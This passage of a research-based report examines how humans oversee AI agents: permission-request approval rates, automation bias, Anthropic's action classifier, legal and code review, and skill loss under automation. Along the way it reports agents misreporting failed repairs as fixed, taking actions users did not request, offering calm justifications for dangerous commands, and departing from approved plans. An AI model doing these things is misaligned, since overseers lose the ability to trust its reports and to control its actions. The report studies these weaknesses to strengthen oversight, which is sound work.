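| Monitoring afterwards | Logs from outside the agent, and a measure of the result | An agent reports a repair that didn't work |

Approval requests often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

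The agent's description of a command can also mislead reviewers, because it may include a calm reason for a dangerous action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness show its own warning first, in a separate row, and reveal any hidden characters that disguise the command.

In a finished document, a wrong statement is much easier to find than a missing one. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a cited case but can find an omitted one only by redoing the research. AI reviewers also have trouble finding omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were passages Litvak had deleted.

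Monitoring requires evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 62.6% of whom had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Monitoring can stop an error from recurring, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo.

### How carefully users read approval requests

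Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are safe, so this high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

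The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it was replacing permission requests with an automated check. But real users don't seem to read the requests closely either, since Anthropic's usage data show that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

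Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents how they handle permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described careful reading as exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of using a faster tool.

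Approval becomes automatic because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 200 requests a day, needs 15 seconds to read each one, and faces one dangerous request in every 2,000. Reading them all takes 50 minutes a day and turns up one dangerous request every ten working days. On the other nine days, approving everything unread gives the same result and saves 50 minutes, so over time the developer comes to see reading as a waste of time.

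Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to research on two kinds of thinking. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thought mid-task. Reviewers have to make that switch when a dangerous request arrives after fifty harmless ones.

### Asking less often

One possible remedy is for agents to ask for approval only before actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data or spending money. Practitioners say this would help, and 76.6% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues reported checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others.

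The closest experimental test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), is less encouraging. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve or refuse each action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

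The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but they also weakened protection. The third group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with roughly 60% for the group that decided on each action and 54% for automated review. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

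Yan's study shows that asking about the right kinds of action isn't enough, although the groups differed in several ways, so it can't establish that fewer requests caused the weaker protection. A participant who sees "delete these files" also has to remember whether the task required deleting them. Showing the user's original instruction beside the action might help, though Yan did not test this.

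Reviewers can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read the plans. But many of these rejections may be about design rather than danger. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although an agent can depart from its plan.

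Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked, which a buyer would also need to know.

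Anthropic then examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users choose the mode and may choose differently for risky work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier also misses 11% of dangerous commands, so it can't replace credentials that block them.

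### Checking finished legal work

People do much better when they have a definite list of things to check and can see the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 66 law students and real debt cases from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but must first confirm that the creditor's papers are in order.

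The students had up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met each of seven requirements, such as sworn evidence for the date of the last payment. One group worked without the AI assistant, while the other saw its recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file. The researchers planted neither the defects in the cases nor the assistant's mistakes.

| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
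|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, average over the seven requirements | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | Not given | 75 |
| Time per requirement | About 49 seconds | Not given | About 37 seconds |

The students worked faster and more accurately with the assistant, but they were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, so they must also have overruled some of its correct recommendations. Human reviewers can therefore catch most errors and still improve overall accuracy only slightly.

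The court itself had done worse than either group. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 cases in which a creditor had requested a default judgment, and the court had granted all of them, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case and no explicit checklist like the one the students used. Students working without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects, so more time and a checklist may matter at least as much as the assistant.

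These were students in a four-hour study, not practising lawyers with a deadline, but court records show that errors get past lawyers in practice. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 filings with invented citations, some of them filed by people without a lawyer. The paper also tested automated checks on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. A lawyer who gets that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, just as developers ignore approval requests.

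### Software and finance

AI assistance has not clearly improved code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the issues it raised. Reviewing an agent's code can also take more work than reviewing a person's. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

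Evidence from finance is much weaker. In *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), a survey by Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, 62% of respondents said an AI-generated error had reached a client. The survey counts an analyst who has seen one error in a thousand documents the same as one who sees errors every week, so it can't show how many errors reviewers miss.

### Automation bias

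Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Evidence Investor describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which participants accepted 73.2% of an AI's wrong answers. Access to the AI also raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half its answers were wrong.

Professionals seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found this bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The four that found none all used experts on suitable tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases,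 compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that experts show automation bias too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it. Warnings had only a narrow effect in a Boston University experiment reported by Scientific American. Researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics.

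The order in which reviewers work may matter more than warnings. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A partner who lists the expected risks in a deal before opening the agent's memo can check whether the memo omits any of them. This takes longer than reading the memo alone, but much less time than repeating the whole review.

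### How a better agent can leave as many errors

Suppose 5% of an agent's 1,000 documents contain one error each, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. A better agent then halves the error rate. All these rates are assumptions, including the fall in the reviewers' catch rate to 40% in the last column.

| | First agent | Better agent, same care | Better agent, relaxed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
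| Documents with an error | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Share caught | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 35 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Errors remaining | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |

If reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the better agent's errors, clients receive as many errors as they did with the first agent, and if reviewers catch less than that, clients receive more. Reviewers have a reason to relax, because they used to catch an error in about every 29 documents and now catch one in every 100.

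The firm can't detect this from its own records, which show only the errors its reviewers caught. That number has fallen from 35 to 10, which looks like a large improvement in the agent. The firm won't know about the 15 errors that got through unless clients complain.

The share of errors caught can also fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose the original 50 errors were 30 wrong statements, of which reviewers caught 27, and 20 omissions, of which they caught 8. If the better agent eliminates 25 wrong statements but no omissions, reviewers who catch each type at the same rate will catch about half of the remaining errors, because most of those are omissions.

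A firm can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in some documents, as Litvak did, and removing any that reviewers miss before the documents go out. With 50 planted errors, reviewers who catch 70% would find about 35, and those who catch 40% about 20. The planted errors should include omissions, or the test will overstate the share that reviewers catch. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

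### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how operators gradually lose skill when their work is automated. Designers automate the work they know how to automate, which is mostly routine, and leave operators responsible for abnormal situations, which are the hardest. But operators learn how a system behaves by doing the routine work, so automation also takes away their practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more skill and training than before, and recommended regular hands-on control and practice in simulators.

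Gan and Gan model part of this mathematically. In their model, an organisation pays to maintain its staff's skills, and an automated checker finds errors alongside them. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors skilled staff find while it is running, so the organisation spends less on practice. In their numerical example, the staff and the weakest checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and the staff still detect 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the best checker, detection rises to 99.3%, but the organisation stops routine practice and its staff detect only 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures depend on chosen assumptions, but they show that even managers who foresee the loss of skill may accept it to save money.

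The closest real evidence comes from medicine. An observational study found that doctors working without AI detected adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. Gan and Gan caution that changes in patients or in doctors' effort could also explain the fall.

### Does it hold for incident response?

An account from Palcuie, the reliability engineer at Anthropic, fits Bainbridge's argument well. He describes a recurring fault in the servers that run Claude. When these servers lose their cache of intermediate results, they have to process many prompts again, and requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He recognises the fault because he has seen it so often, but he thinks a new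 colleague would accept Claude's explanation.

He also worries about how that colleague will learn. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback that works, the engineer who approved it may have learned nothing. Junior engineers would lose the easy incidents that used to train them. Engineers who use agents that investigate first, like the Kiro team's, still make the final decision but do less of the searching that leads to it.

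The same talk also describes incidents in which Claude helped engineers. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a series of server errors to about 200 accounts, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug. In another incident, a colleague with two or three months on the team used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading the logs. An agent can therefore help both experts and beginners today, even if it leaves them less able to work without it in a few years.

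In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (2026) predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. Kalache works for Rootly, an incident-response company that has helped build a simulator for training engineers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Neither he nor Palcuie offers measurements, but a company could test the prediction by having engineers diagnose simulated faults without AI every few months and comparing their results over time.

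Other industries already require practice. Gan and Gan note that US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings in an aircraft type every 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. But practice at the controls may not be enough for incident response, because engineers need diagnostic skill most. A simulator study found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand.
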